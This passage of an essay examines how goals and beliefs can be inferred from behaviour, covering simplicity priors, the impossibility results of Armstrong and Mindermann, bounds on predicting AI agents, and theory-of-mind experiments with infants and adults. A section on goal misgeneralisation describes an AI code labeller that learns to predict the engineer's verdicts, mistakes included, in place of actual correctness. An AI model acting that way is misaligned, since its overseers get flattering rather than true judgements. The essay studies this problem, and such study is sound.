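| 8 | 96 | 60 | 10 | 55.0 |
| 9 | 108 | 60 | 10 | 60.7 |
| 20 | 240 | 60 | 10 | 122.6 |

If the agent plans perfectly, the rule loses its 50-bit lead by the ninth maze. If the agent slips often enough to make the description by goals wrong at 5 per cent of junctions, while the rule is still wrong at 10 per cent, the description by goals also needs about 3.4 bits a maze to correct its errors and doesn't overtake the rule until the 23rd maze. An observer therefore needs a longer record to recognise a clumsy planner as a planner.

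The same figures illustrate the constant factor. Suppose that the planner accounts for 40 of the 60 bits, and that turning the corner rule into a policy-copying utility function takes 5. Under the policy prior, the rule starts 50 bits ahead. Under the goal-belief prior, the planner's bits don't count, so the pair for the cheese takes 20 bits, the pair for the rule takes 15, and the rule starts only 5 bits ahead. The two leads differ by 45 bits, 40 for the planner and 5 for copying the rule. With errors at 10 per cent of junctions, an observer with the goal-belief prior switches to the cheese after one maze. An observer with the policy prior switches after nine, and from then on both favour the same description.

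Then somebody moves the cheese to the bottom left, where the agent can see it. If the maze is an old one, the route table predicts the old route to the top right. If the maze is new, the table has no entry for it, so all 4,096 routes are equally likely. The corner rule predicts that the agent will go to the top right in either case. The description by goals predicts that it will go to the bottom left. But if the agent can't see the cheese and still believes it is in the usual corner, the description by goals predicts that the agent will also go to the top right.

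The observer who prefers goals still can't tell from this record which goal the agent has. "Reach the top right-hand corner" takes about as many bits as "get the cheese", and with the same map and planner it fits every turn, including the detours. The detours are evidence that the agent plans its route, but not of where it is trying to go. Only mazes with the cheese somewhere else can show that, so experimenters who study trained maze agents move the cheese.

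One such maze can provide as much evidence against the corner rule as about seven ordinary mazes with detours. If the agent goes for the cheese and so breaks the rule at all 12 junctions, describing its turns with the rule takes about 40 more bits, even with the rule's allowance for errors.

### Bennett's objection to simplicity

Both priors rest on the assumption that short descriptions are a good guide to unseen behaviour. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) argues that choosing the shortest hypothesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best chance of generalising. It recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis, which is the one that excludes the fewest possibilities while still fitting the examples.

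In Bennett's formalism, a statement is a set of basic facts, and its length is the number of facts in it. Its weakness is the number of possible statements that contain it. In his counterexample, which has six complete cases, two hypotheses fit the examples equally well. One is the single fact z, which holds in two of the cases. The other is the pair of facts j and k, which hold together in four. The first is shorter and the second is weaker, so selecting the shortest hypothesis gives a different result from selecting the weakest. Bennett argues that if all tasks are equally probable, the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to generalize from the examples to the larger task they come from.

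He also ran an experiment on binary addition and multiplication. He gave a program some of the 16 correct eight-bit strings for an operation, and it found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted them and used each to reconstruct the full set. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis reproduced the whole set in 68 per cent of trials and the shortest in 24 per cent. For multiplication the figures were 46 and 21 per cent. Bennett reports that the weakest hypothesis generalised 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest, but the ends of this range are less reliable. The fivefold figure compares 5 per cent with 1 per cent, and the lowest compares 11 per cent with 10, a difference well within the margin of error.

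*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) restates the objection as one about simple policies. In that paper, a "policy" is a constraint on which outputs are acceptable, and it may accept several. For the two priors, Ruth's policy picks one action after every history. Two complete policies exclude equally many alternatives, so weakness can't rank them. It can rank partial descriptions of her, and it ranks "on ordinary mornings she takes the train" above "she always walks to the station". This ranking helps an observer avoid claiming too much, but it doesn't help them guess what she will do tomorrow.

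The two settings also measure length differently, since Bennett counts facts in a fixed vocabulary, whereas K is the length of the shortest program. The program in the arithmetic experiment had to build its hypotheses from "and", "or" and "not" applied to single bits. In a language with a word for addition, "the output is the sum of the inputs" would be very short and would generalise perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that the shortest formula in a poorly suited language can be a bad guess, but advocates of either prior can accept that.

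A more serious weakness of the theoretical argument is that it assumes all tasks are equally probable. Ebtekar and colleagues show that an assumption of this kind makes it impossible to generalize from examples. Suppose a function F assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 a value in the same range, and an observer learns that F(4) = 4, F(8) = 8 and F(11) = 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value for F(0). If all functions are equally probable, the observer learns nothing about F(0) from the three examples, and no method of choosing a hypothesis can predict it better than chance.

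Bennett's result appears to avoid this by using a lenient standard of success. His proof counts the sets of further outputs that a hypothesis permits, and each extra permitted output doubles the count. But his definition requires a hypothesis to permit all the correct outputs for a task's inputs and no others. Under that definition, each hypothesis solves exactly one task for any given set of inputs, however weak it is, so counting all tasks equally would seem to favour neither weak hypotheses nor short ones. The argument works if a hypothesis only has to permit all the correct outputs, but an observer could meet that standard by predicting only that Ruth will do something.

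The assumption that all tasks are equally probable also fits agents badly, because agents come from training, evolution or upbringing, none of which produces all possible behaviours equally often. Critics have made a similar complaint about a no-free-lunch theorem, a result on the limits of machine learning whose worst case is a uniform distribution of inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that they have often argued that real data is unlikely to follow such a distribution, so the theorem has little relevance to practical machine learning.

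Bennett's stronger point is that simplicity can only be a guide within a limited vocabulary. He shows that if the vocabulary contains a single term for every possible fact, then every constraint can be stated in one term and all are equally simple. He argues that simplicity so often works in practice because engineers design languages to be versatile and natural selection favours organisms that adapt. Constraints that are useful in many situations therefore tend to end up with short forms. If that is right, a short description in terms of wanting and believing is worth taking seriously, because the people who shaped those words had to deal with many kinds of agent in many situations. But the words may then be a poor fit for agents unlike any those people had met.

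This objection counts equally against both priors, because both measure length in some language, so neither can rest on simplicity alone. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) distinguishes two ways to defend a preference for simple models, as a basic principle of induction or as a consequence of living in a world that produces simple data. For agents, researchers can investigate the second defence by examining whether training and selection tend to produce compact goals, compact habits or neither.

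## Many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour

Even if training and selection do tend to produce compact goals, an observer still has to work out which goals a particular agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the agent's behaviour is enough to identify them. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer knows the agent's complete policy, for every situation, and how its surroundings respond to each action, so there is nothing left to predict.

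### Planners and rewards

In their formalism, a reward function R gives every combination of a situation and an action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the agent's policy is

π = p(R)

The planner in the example of Ruth's closed line always picked the action with the highest expected utility. Here it can choose arbitrarily bad actions, because it has to include all the agent's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows π and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it.

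Every reward function is compatible with the policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So the policy alone can't rule out any goal.

Ruth is offered an apple or a bag of crisps and takes the crisps. She has one of three possible goals: she prefers the apple, prefers the crisps or doesn't care. A planner assigns a choice to each goal, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 planner-goal pairs. Her choice rules out 12 pairs, but leaves four planners for each goal. An observer who started out thinking all 24 pairs equally likely will therefore still think the three goals equally likely.

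Watching an agent in more situations helps identify its goal if the agent always acts optimally. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites a result that an observer can fully determine such an agent's reward function only by knowing its optimal policy in several environments. If the agent may be irrational, more observations don't help, because the observer can always explain a new choice by changing the assumed planner and keeping the goal.

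This matters most to someone who wants to act on Ruth's behalf. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy her helper follows, some reward function compatible with her behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

### Why simplicity may not pick the intended pair

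Impossibility results of this kind usually go away once the observer prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this one doesn't, and they begin with three pairs that anyone can build from the policy itself:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a policy-copying reward function
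- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the policy-copying function negated

They call these pairs degenerate. Suppose Ruth takes an apple on evenings when she is rested and crisps when she is tired. Her friends think she wants apples and gives in when tired. In a made-up language, naming a snack takes 2 bits, as does each of the phrases "nothing matters", "take the better" and "take the worse". Distinguishing rested evenings from tired ones takes another 6 bits.

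| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | Apple when rested, crisps when tired | 2 + 10 |
| Apple when rested, crisps when tired | Take the better | 10 + 2 |
| Crisps when rested, apple when tired | Take the worse | 10 + 2 |
| Apple | Take the better when rested, the worse when tired | 2 + 10 |
| Crisps | Take the worse when rested, the better when tired | 2 + 10 |

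The fourth row is her friends' theory, and it has the same description length as the three degenerate pairs above it. Ruth behaves differently when she is tired, so every description has to include that distinction once, and in this language it adds the same length whether it goes into her goals or her planner. Six more pairs are also 12 bits long. In one of them she wants apples, takes the better snack when rested, and simply reaches for crisps when tired. Of the eleven pairs, five imply that she wants the apple on a tired evening, five that she wants the crisps, and one that she doesn't care.

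Different prices would break some of these ties, but the symmetry between apples and crisps is hard to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that negating both the planner and the reward function in a compatible pair always gives another compatible pair of about the same length. So simplicity can't distinguish a person who is good at getting what she wants from one who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it.

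Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, mostly from qualitative arguments, that for real people the intended pair is more complex than the simplest alternatives, not just equally complex. It has to specify how far each decision falls short of the person's goals, and human errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that treats this effect as a bias has to account for such differences. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so any division of behaviour into goals and mistakes would contain information about whoever made it.

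### Whether Occam's razor could still be enough

A critic accepted that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest program for the policy, but suggested that the shortest way to generate a lifetime of Ruth's behaviour may be to write down what she wants and how she goes about getting it. A degenerate pair would then have to contain the intended pair to reproduce her policy. It would therefore be slightly longer, and a search for the simplest pair would find the intended one first.

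Nothing in the conjecture's supporting arguments excludes this. A pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate an enormously complex policy. The critic also thought that the reasoning, if it worked, would show that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people conclude. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and physics has degenerate pairs too. For example, the universe might have begun as an empty void, with a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The critic didn't claim that Occam's razor is sufficient, and suspected for other reasons that it isn't.

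The best answer to the critic is that a program for the intended pair must both produce Ruth's behaviour and specify which of her actions were mistakes. Nobody has shown whether the mistakes follow easily from the behaviour. If they do, this program can be as short as one that only produces the behaviour.

But even if the critic is right, the intended pair is only a few bits simpler than its rivals. If copying a policy into a reward function takes 5 bits, the intended pair is 32 times as probable as the pair that does this, which is a useful margin. Negating both halves might take only one or two bits, and the negated pair would then be a half or a quarter as probable as the intended one. Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and which nobody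 could learn from observation alone.

### What this means for prediction

In the discussion that followed, one participant replied to the critic that an observer with a short program for the whole policy can predict behaviour by running it, without dividing the behaviour into a planner and a goal. But the division is needed to answer counterfactual questions, such as what Ruth would do if she never made mistakes.

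That is right for an observer who has the whole policy. An observer who has seen only part of it has to predict the rest, and different pairs of goals and beliefs lead to different predictions. Suppose that one morning Ruth is rested, but knows she will be tired in the evening. She receives a box that can lock the crisps away until the next day. If she always wants apples but gives in to crisps when tired, she will lock the box. If she wants apples when rested and crisps when tired, and always takes the better option, she will leave it open. If she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule about snacks, the rule gives no prediction, because it doesn't cover boxes.

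The negated version of her friends' theory also predicts that Ruth will lock the box. In this version, she wants crisps but takes the worse option when rested, and an evening without crisps is worse. If both halves of a pair carry over to a new situation, both halves of its negation do too, so the two always predict the same action. Someone who only wants to predict what Ruth will do can ignore the difference, but someone buying her a present needs to know what she wants.

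Of the eleven shortest pairs, four predict that she will lock the box, two predict that she won't, and five make no prediction. If each of those five counts as a 50 per cent chance, the probability that she locks it is 59 per cent. The goal-belief prior would give a much more definite prediction, because it uses one planner that always takes the best action. Only one of the eleven pairs has such a planner, and it predicts that she will leave the box open. That prediction would be wrong for anyone who knows they give in to temptation and takes precautions. Fixing the planner makes predictions definite, but their accuracy depends on the assumption that the agent makes no systematic mistakes. This assumption is more plausible for the highly capable agents in the 2021 claim than for a tired person choosing a snack.

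### Trading beliefs against goals

Even with the planner fixed, the observer can explain the same behaviour by attributing different goals or beliefs to the agent. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a case where behaviour reveals beliefs because the observer already knows the goal. An agent that wants to cure a patient chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent what α is, and finds the α at which the agent switches treatments, where both have the same expected utility.

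For example, suppose that treatment A can work only when the variable is 1, treatment B can work only when it is 0, and the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.6. If the observer knows that the agent expects A to cure half the patients it can work for, the observer can solve 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 × b to find that the agent expects B to cure 75 per cent of the patients it can work for.

But perhaps the agent dislikes B's side effects and values a cure by B at 0.75 of a cure by A. If it also expects B to cure everyone it can work for, it will still switch at 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 × 1 × 0.75. If a new version of B has no side effects, the first agent will still switch at 0.6, but the second will switch at about 0.67. At α = 0.63 they will choose different treatments, although they behaved identically before.

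Levine concludes that, without further assumptions, an observer can't recover both an agent's goal and its world-model from its behaviour. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also warns that an observer who relies on the policy alone may recover a world-model that rationalises what the agent did but doesn't match how the world works.

### How much past behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate what an observer can still predict when the goal and the planner are not in doubt. They assume that a world-model guides the agent's behaviour, and represent it as a set of equations that derive each variable from its causes and from chance. The equations have to track what the agent does, but they needn't resemble anything inside it. Bellot and colleagues make three further assumptions:

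- The agent's beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct for its training environment. They call this grounding.
- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own world-model.
- The observer sees the agent's circumstances, decisions and resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has data on every available decision.

This leaves open only what the agent believes about conditions outside its training. Suppose somebody imposes a condition z on every case and tells the agent. The preference gap between two decisions, d and d*, is the expected utility of d minus that of d* under z, according to the agent's world-model. The observer calculates the smallest gap across all admissible world-models. If that gap is above zero, the agent won't choose d*.

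The bound has a simple form when each decision either succeeds or fails and the agent knows nothing else about the individual case:

smallest gap = P(z and success, given d) + P(z and failure, given d*) − 1

Both probabilities come from the training environment. In cases where z held, the agent's beliefs match what happened. In all other cases, the agent might believe that under z the decision d would always fail and d* would always succeed, and the formula assumes that it does. Neither probability can exceed the share of training cases in which z held. So when z was equally common under both decisions, the bound can be positive only if z held in more than half of the cases. If z never held in training, the bound is −1, the lowest possible gap.

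Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Patients are of five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is.

| Patient type | Blood pressure already at the new level | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

In training, treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so the system prefers treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the level that types 1 and 4 already have. Treatment 1 works for both of those types, and treatment 0 fails for one of them. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.8. Both gaps are negative, so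 the observer can't rule out either choice.

Bellot and colleagues describe two world-models that fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions for the new patients. Under the first, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of them and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Under the second, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent, so the system would choose treatment 0 instead.

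With different data, the bound could rule out a treatment. Suppose that, of all patients, 90 per cent already had the new blood pressure, 80 per cent had both that pressure and a success with treatment 1, and 70 per cent had both that pressure and a failure with treatment 0. The smallest gap would then be 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so the observer could be sure that the system won't choose treatment 0.

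Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs about its training environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the smallest gap for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The system may also have learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measure the observer sees. If its notion agrees in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the observed measure indicates health, the smallest gap is at least −0.64. The observer can infer nothing from past behaviour if they don't know how the two are related, or if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Data from more training environments or knowledge of which variables affect which can narrow the range again.

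### Training that doesn't separate two goals

Knowing how an agent was trained may not be enough to infer its goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma to this effect in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions. The lemma concerns training procedures that could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function and another that leads to much worse results outside training, such a procedure may produce an agent that competently pursues the other function outside training. This is goal misgeneralisation, which researchers have also observed in trained networks.

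The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions, since the misgeneralising agent is one of those the procedure might produce. It matters because its condition is easily met. For example, if the cheese is always in the top right-hand corner in a series of mazes, an agent that goes there could want either the cheese or the corner.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label in training is right, the system might learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, optimal performance requires reproducing them. This removes the ambiguity but favours the wrong goal, which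 is to predict what the engineer would say.

The lemma shows only that misgeneralisation may occur, and it assumes a procedure that doesn't favour any optimal agent over another. A procedure that favours simple goals might avoid misgeneralisation, or might make it certain if the unintended goal is simpler.

### How far simplicity narrows the predictions

The bounds on the medical system count all admissible world-models equally, including very contrived ones. A goal-belief prior gives more weight to simpler ones, which makes a considerable difference here. The simplest belief about the second drug is that changing blood pressure has no effect on whether a treatment works. Treatment 1 would then still work for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. Another simple belief is that blood pressure determines how well each treatment works, so the new patients will respond like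 those who already had the new level. Treatment 1 would then work for 100 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 50 per cent. Under either belief, the system gives treatment 1.

The system would choose treatment 0 only if it had a stranger world-model. In the one that Bellot and colleagues construct, the second drug stops treatment 1 from working for type 2 and makes treatment 0 work for types 2 and 5. If describing those exceptions takes ten bits, a simplicity prior makes this world-model about a thousand times less probable than one without them. The observer can then predict treatment 1 with some confidence, though without the guarantee that a positive bound would give. But drugs do interact in odd ways, and a well-informed system may believe something complicated because it is true.

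The prior helps much less with the system that labels code. "Label the code by whether it is correct" and "label the code by what the engineer would say" are both short goals. The second needs a model of the engineer, but a system trained on large amounts of human writing may already have one. If the two descriptions differ in length by one bit, the observer gives one goal a probability of two thirds and the other one third, so the observer has little idea what the system will do with a fault that the engineer would miss. As with the cheese and the corner, more examples of the same kind don't change those odds, and only code that the engineer gets wrong can show which goal the system has.

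## How people use goals and beliefs to predict unusual behaviour

Ruth's colleagues can't identify her goals with certainty from her behaviour either. But when they hear that her railway line is closed, most will expect her to find another way to work and won't cancel the nine o'clock meeting.

The 2021 claim's argument about people relies on this everyday skill. Nobody can see goals and beliefs, so describing people by them takes more effort than saying "she always takes the train" or "he never drinks on duty". The claim's proponent inferred from this extra effort that goals and beliefs must add some predictive power.

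The inference fails if people work out others' goals and beliefs for some reason other than prediction. It also fails if they do use goals and beliefs to predict but predict badly, as people did with horoscopes for centuries.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this practice taking the "intentional stance". It means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to act on them sensibly. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes Dennett's central assumption as a principle of rationality: agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs.

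The intentional stance is attractive because it requires little information or computation. To predict from physics that Ruth will be at the bus stop tomorrow, an observer would need to know the state of her brain and of everything that will reach her eyes and ears overnight, and no computer could do the calculation. An observer who takes the intentional stance needs only her goal, a bus map and the notice about the repairs. If news of the sick drivers arrives, this observer can add it and predict that Ruth will take a taxi, whereas the physical calculation would have to start again.

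Predicting Ruth from her goals and beliefs takes less work than predicting her from physics, but so does predicting her from her habits. Nobody was proposing to use physics, so the useful comparison is between goals and habits. Psychologists have made this comparison with infants.

### What infants expect when an obstacle disappears

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1993), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, count an infant as attributing goals only if it can work out which action would be most rational for the agent in a new situation, and expects the agent to take it. Telling agents from other objects and using gestures to communicate aren't enough, because simpler processes could explain both.

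*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the resulting experiment and a 1999 follow-up. Infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two new films, one in which the ball made the same jump and one in which it went straight to the second ball.

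Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked significantly longer at the pointless jump than at the straight path, even though they had never seen the ball take the straight path. This suggests they had learned where the ball was going, rather than only how it moved.

A control group saw almost the same first film, except that the obstacle stood behind the moving ball, so the jump served no purpose. These infants' looking times provided no evidence that they had attributed a goal to the ball. The difference between the groups suggests that the first group didn't simply find jumps more interesting than straight lines.

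Csibra reviews several related studies:

- A large ball chased a small one that had slipped through a narrow gap, and had to go around the barriers. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour.
- A hand opened one of two transparent boxes and took out a toy. When the toys changed places, 12-month-olds looked longer if the hand went to the same box as before. They formed no such expectation if the toys had been in front of the boxes all along, so that opening a box was pointless.
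- A woman switched on a light with her forehead while both her hands were busy holding a blanket around her. Only a minority of 14-month-olds copied the use of the forehead, although most infants do copy it when the model's hands are free.

The assumption that agents take efficient routes to their goals covers the jumping ball, hands and boxes, and a chase through a widened gap. A short policy such as "go straight to the other ball and jump over anything in the way" predicts the jumping ball's straight path just as well, but each of the other cases would need its own rule.

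These results support the use of goals better than the use of beliefs. Csibra argues that infants can relate an action to its end state and surroundings without attributing any mental state to the agent, which he calls the teleological stance. An infant taking this stance can expect the ball to move efficiently given its actual surroundings, but can't expect Ruth to walk to the locked gate because she missed the notice. Csibra suggests that during their second year, children begin to attribute mental states based on actions.

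Looking time is also an imperfect measure of prediction, because an infant may stare at a pointless jump that looks odd once it has happened, without having predicted anything. The study *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* measured both looking time and predictive gaze, meaning where infants looked before the agent reappeared from behind a cover. The two measures gave different results.

### Planning in reverse

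Adults can state their predictions, so researchers can compare them with the output of a formal model. The 2009 study by Baker and colleagues models an observer who runs a planner backwards, using Bayes' rule to go from actions to a goal:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from the planner, and the second is the observer's prior over goals. The planner sometimes makes mistakes because it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). An action's value is higher when reaching the goal through it is expected to take less effort. The planner nearly always takes the best action when β is high and chooses almost at random when β is low.

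To predict what the agent will do next, the observer averages over the goals that are still possible:

P(new actions | old actions, surroundings) = Σ P(new actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | old actions, surroundings)

This is how an observer with a goal-belief prior makes predictions, except that here the planner can make mistakes and the agent's beliefs are always true.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked destinations, and rated how likely it was to be heading for each one. Their ratings depended on paths the dot could have taken but didn't. When the dot went around a solid wall, they thought destinations A and B were about equally likely. When it went around a wall with a gap in it, they thought B was less likely, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap.

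The rival model used a simple cue, treating whatever the dot last moved towards as its probable goal. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.96, against 0.97 for the best goal model. In a second experiment, 16 people judged where the dot had been heading at earlier points on its path, and the correlations were 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. The models made similar predictions for most paths in the first experiment, and the cue failed mainly where the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

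The gap was much larger in the third experiment, which asked for predictions. Twenty-three people saw a dot reach its destination from one or more starting points, and then judged which of two paths it would take from a new one. The best goal model had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgments. The cue can't be used to make such predictions by itself, so Baker and colleagues extended it, and the extended version had a correlation of 0.54.

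But a goal model that allowed the dot only one fixed destination failed badly, with a correlation of −0.03. When the dot could change its destination at any time, the correlation was again 0.54. The successful model allowed the dot one stop on the way. Baker and colleagues note that a goal with enough stops can fit any path, the same problem as with the policy-copying utility function. Their model therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. Much like the model, participants inferred a stop when the detour was long, and were more confident when the dot passed through the same point from different starts. This is some evidence that people also give simple goals a higher prior probability.

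The third experiment shows that people carry something more abstract than a sequence of moves into a new situation. It is weaker evidence that they were thinking of goals instead of habits, because "Go to that square, then to the destination" is also a short policy, and it predicts the same path from a new start. Participants had also heard that the dots were intelligent aliens, which encouraged them to see the dots as agents.

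### From a detour to a belief

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs that could be false. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck in the nearer of two parking spaces. A building hides the other space. Lebanese and Mexican trucks also come to the campus on some days. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

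In "Bayesian Theory of Mind: Modeling Joint Belief-Desire Attribution" (2011), participants watched an animation of a student choosing between food trucks. He walked past a Korean truck to see what was behind a building, found a Lebanese truck there, and went back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so participants could not have reached this answer using only a rule that people move towards objects they can see.

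The calculation is the same as before, with beliefs added to goals:

P(desires, beliefs | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | desires, beliefs, surroundings) × P(desires, beliefs | surroundings)

A simplified version with invented numbers can be worked out by hand. The student can rank the three trucks in six ways, and he can start out sure that the hidden space contains the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The observer considers the 18 combinations equally likely. The student makes two decisions and gets each one right with probability 0.9. Walking past the Korean truck is right only if he expects to find a truck he likes better, and turning back is right only if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

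Both decisions are right only if he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and believes that the Mexican truck is behind the building.

| Mistakes required | Combinations | Probability of his actions under each | Share after seeing the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.81 | 40% |
| One | 13 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Two | 4 | 0.01 | 2% |

The probability of the first combination has risen from 6 per cent to 40 per cent. Some of the other combinations also include the belief that the Mexican truck was there, and adding their probabilities to the first gives that belief a probability of 58 per cent, up from 33 per cent before he set off. If the observer assumes that he decides correctly 99 per cent of the time, the probability of that belief is 92 per cent. The strength of the inference therefore depends heavily on how rational the observer takes him to be.

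Suppose that the next day a notice in his office lists the Korean truck in the near space and the Mexican truck in the far one. The observer who reasons about desires and beliefs gives a 64 per cent chance that he will walk to the Mexican truck, or 93 per cent for the more reliable student. However, the obvious habit to infer is that he buys lunch from the Korean truck, because the only lunch anyone has seen him buy was Korean.

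Sixteen participants rated desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. In a second experiment, 176 participants saw the path of someone whose preferences they knew and worked out where three hidden food carts stood. The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked a part, and with a model that maps features of the movement directly onto ratings. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements.

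| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Features of the movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement model matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers had fitted ten weights to the first experiment. They fitted 48 more for the second, and it still did much worse than the full model. Planning models that left out either false beliefs or the effort of walking could hardly predict the belief ratings, and they predicted the desire ratings less well than the full model did.

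All these correlations measure agreement with the people who gave the ratings. The student was fictional, so the ratings could not be checked against a real choice of lunch. The researchers also left out five scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way, although real people sometimes do. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when walking towards food, which is an ancient problem, and may wrongly expect the same rationality elsewhere. They say this could explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so striking.

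The main critic in the 2021 exchange attributed successful predictions about people to everyday psychology, not utility theory. The food-truck model makes that distinction harder to draw, because it represents everyday psychology as expected-utility planning and fits people's judgements closely. But its success is limited to simple movements, and the critic's examples included duties. Many people think they should keep a promise whatever the consequences, and a utility function that captures this is complicated. The claim's proponent replied that such rules are better described as policies.

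### What effort reveals

The failure of the model without walking costs fits a broader idea in developmental psychology, the naive utility calculus, which holds that people assume others weigh the rewards of an action against its costs. Liu and Spelke (2016) cite a 2015 study by Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues for the finding that, by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to agents by assuming that the agents planned their actions to maximise utility.

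The effort someone makes to get a thing helps an observer judge how much they want it. Suppose the trip behind the building and back takes the student 4 units of effort. If he was certain of finding the Mexican truck, he must like its food at least 4 units better than the Korean truck's. If he thought there was only an even chance, he must like it at least 8 units better, since half the time he would walk for nothing. The observer can then predict how far he would walk on another day, which they couldn't do from a record of where he bought lunch. But as with the choice between two treatments, either a confident belief or a strong desire can explain the same behaviour.

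### Whether people attribute goals in order to predict

The experiments show fairly clearly that people form expectations from others' goals, and that adults also form them from others' beliefs. This is not enough to support the everyday argument, which is that people wouldn't take the trouble to work out goals and beliefs unless doing so improved their predictions.

One difficulty for the argument is that people may be unable to avoid seeing behaviour in terms of goals and beliefs, so they might do it even if it didn't help them predict anything. *‘Obsessed with goals’* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes a strong and early human inclination to see behaviour as goal-directed. The 2009 study cites evidence that adults get an impression of mental states from moving shapes even when experimenters tell them not to interpret the shapes that way. A defender of the argument could reply that evolution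 or culture would be unlikely to produce such an elaborate habit without some benefit. That is plausible, but the benefit could be something other than prediction.

Victoria McGeer argues that people often attribute beliefs, emotions and character traits to regulate conduct. Someone who tells Ruth that she is reliable is making sense of her two years of punctual arrivals, and is also letting her know that she ought to turn up tomorrow. Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this kind of influence mindshaping. De Bruin's *First-person Folk Psychology* summarises the position as the view that people attribute mental states more to bring minds into line with shared norms than to predict behaviour. Zawidzki (2026), in the abstract of a keynote lecture, describes a lifelong process, beginning at birth, in which people come to find familiar facts relevant and familiar outcomes preferable, and regulate their own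 behaviour to fit social roles that make them easy to interpret.

If this is right, the everyday argument is much weaker. People might keep talking about goals and beliefs because doing so holds a group together, even if a list of habits predicted everyone's behaviour just as well.

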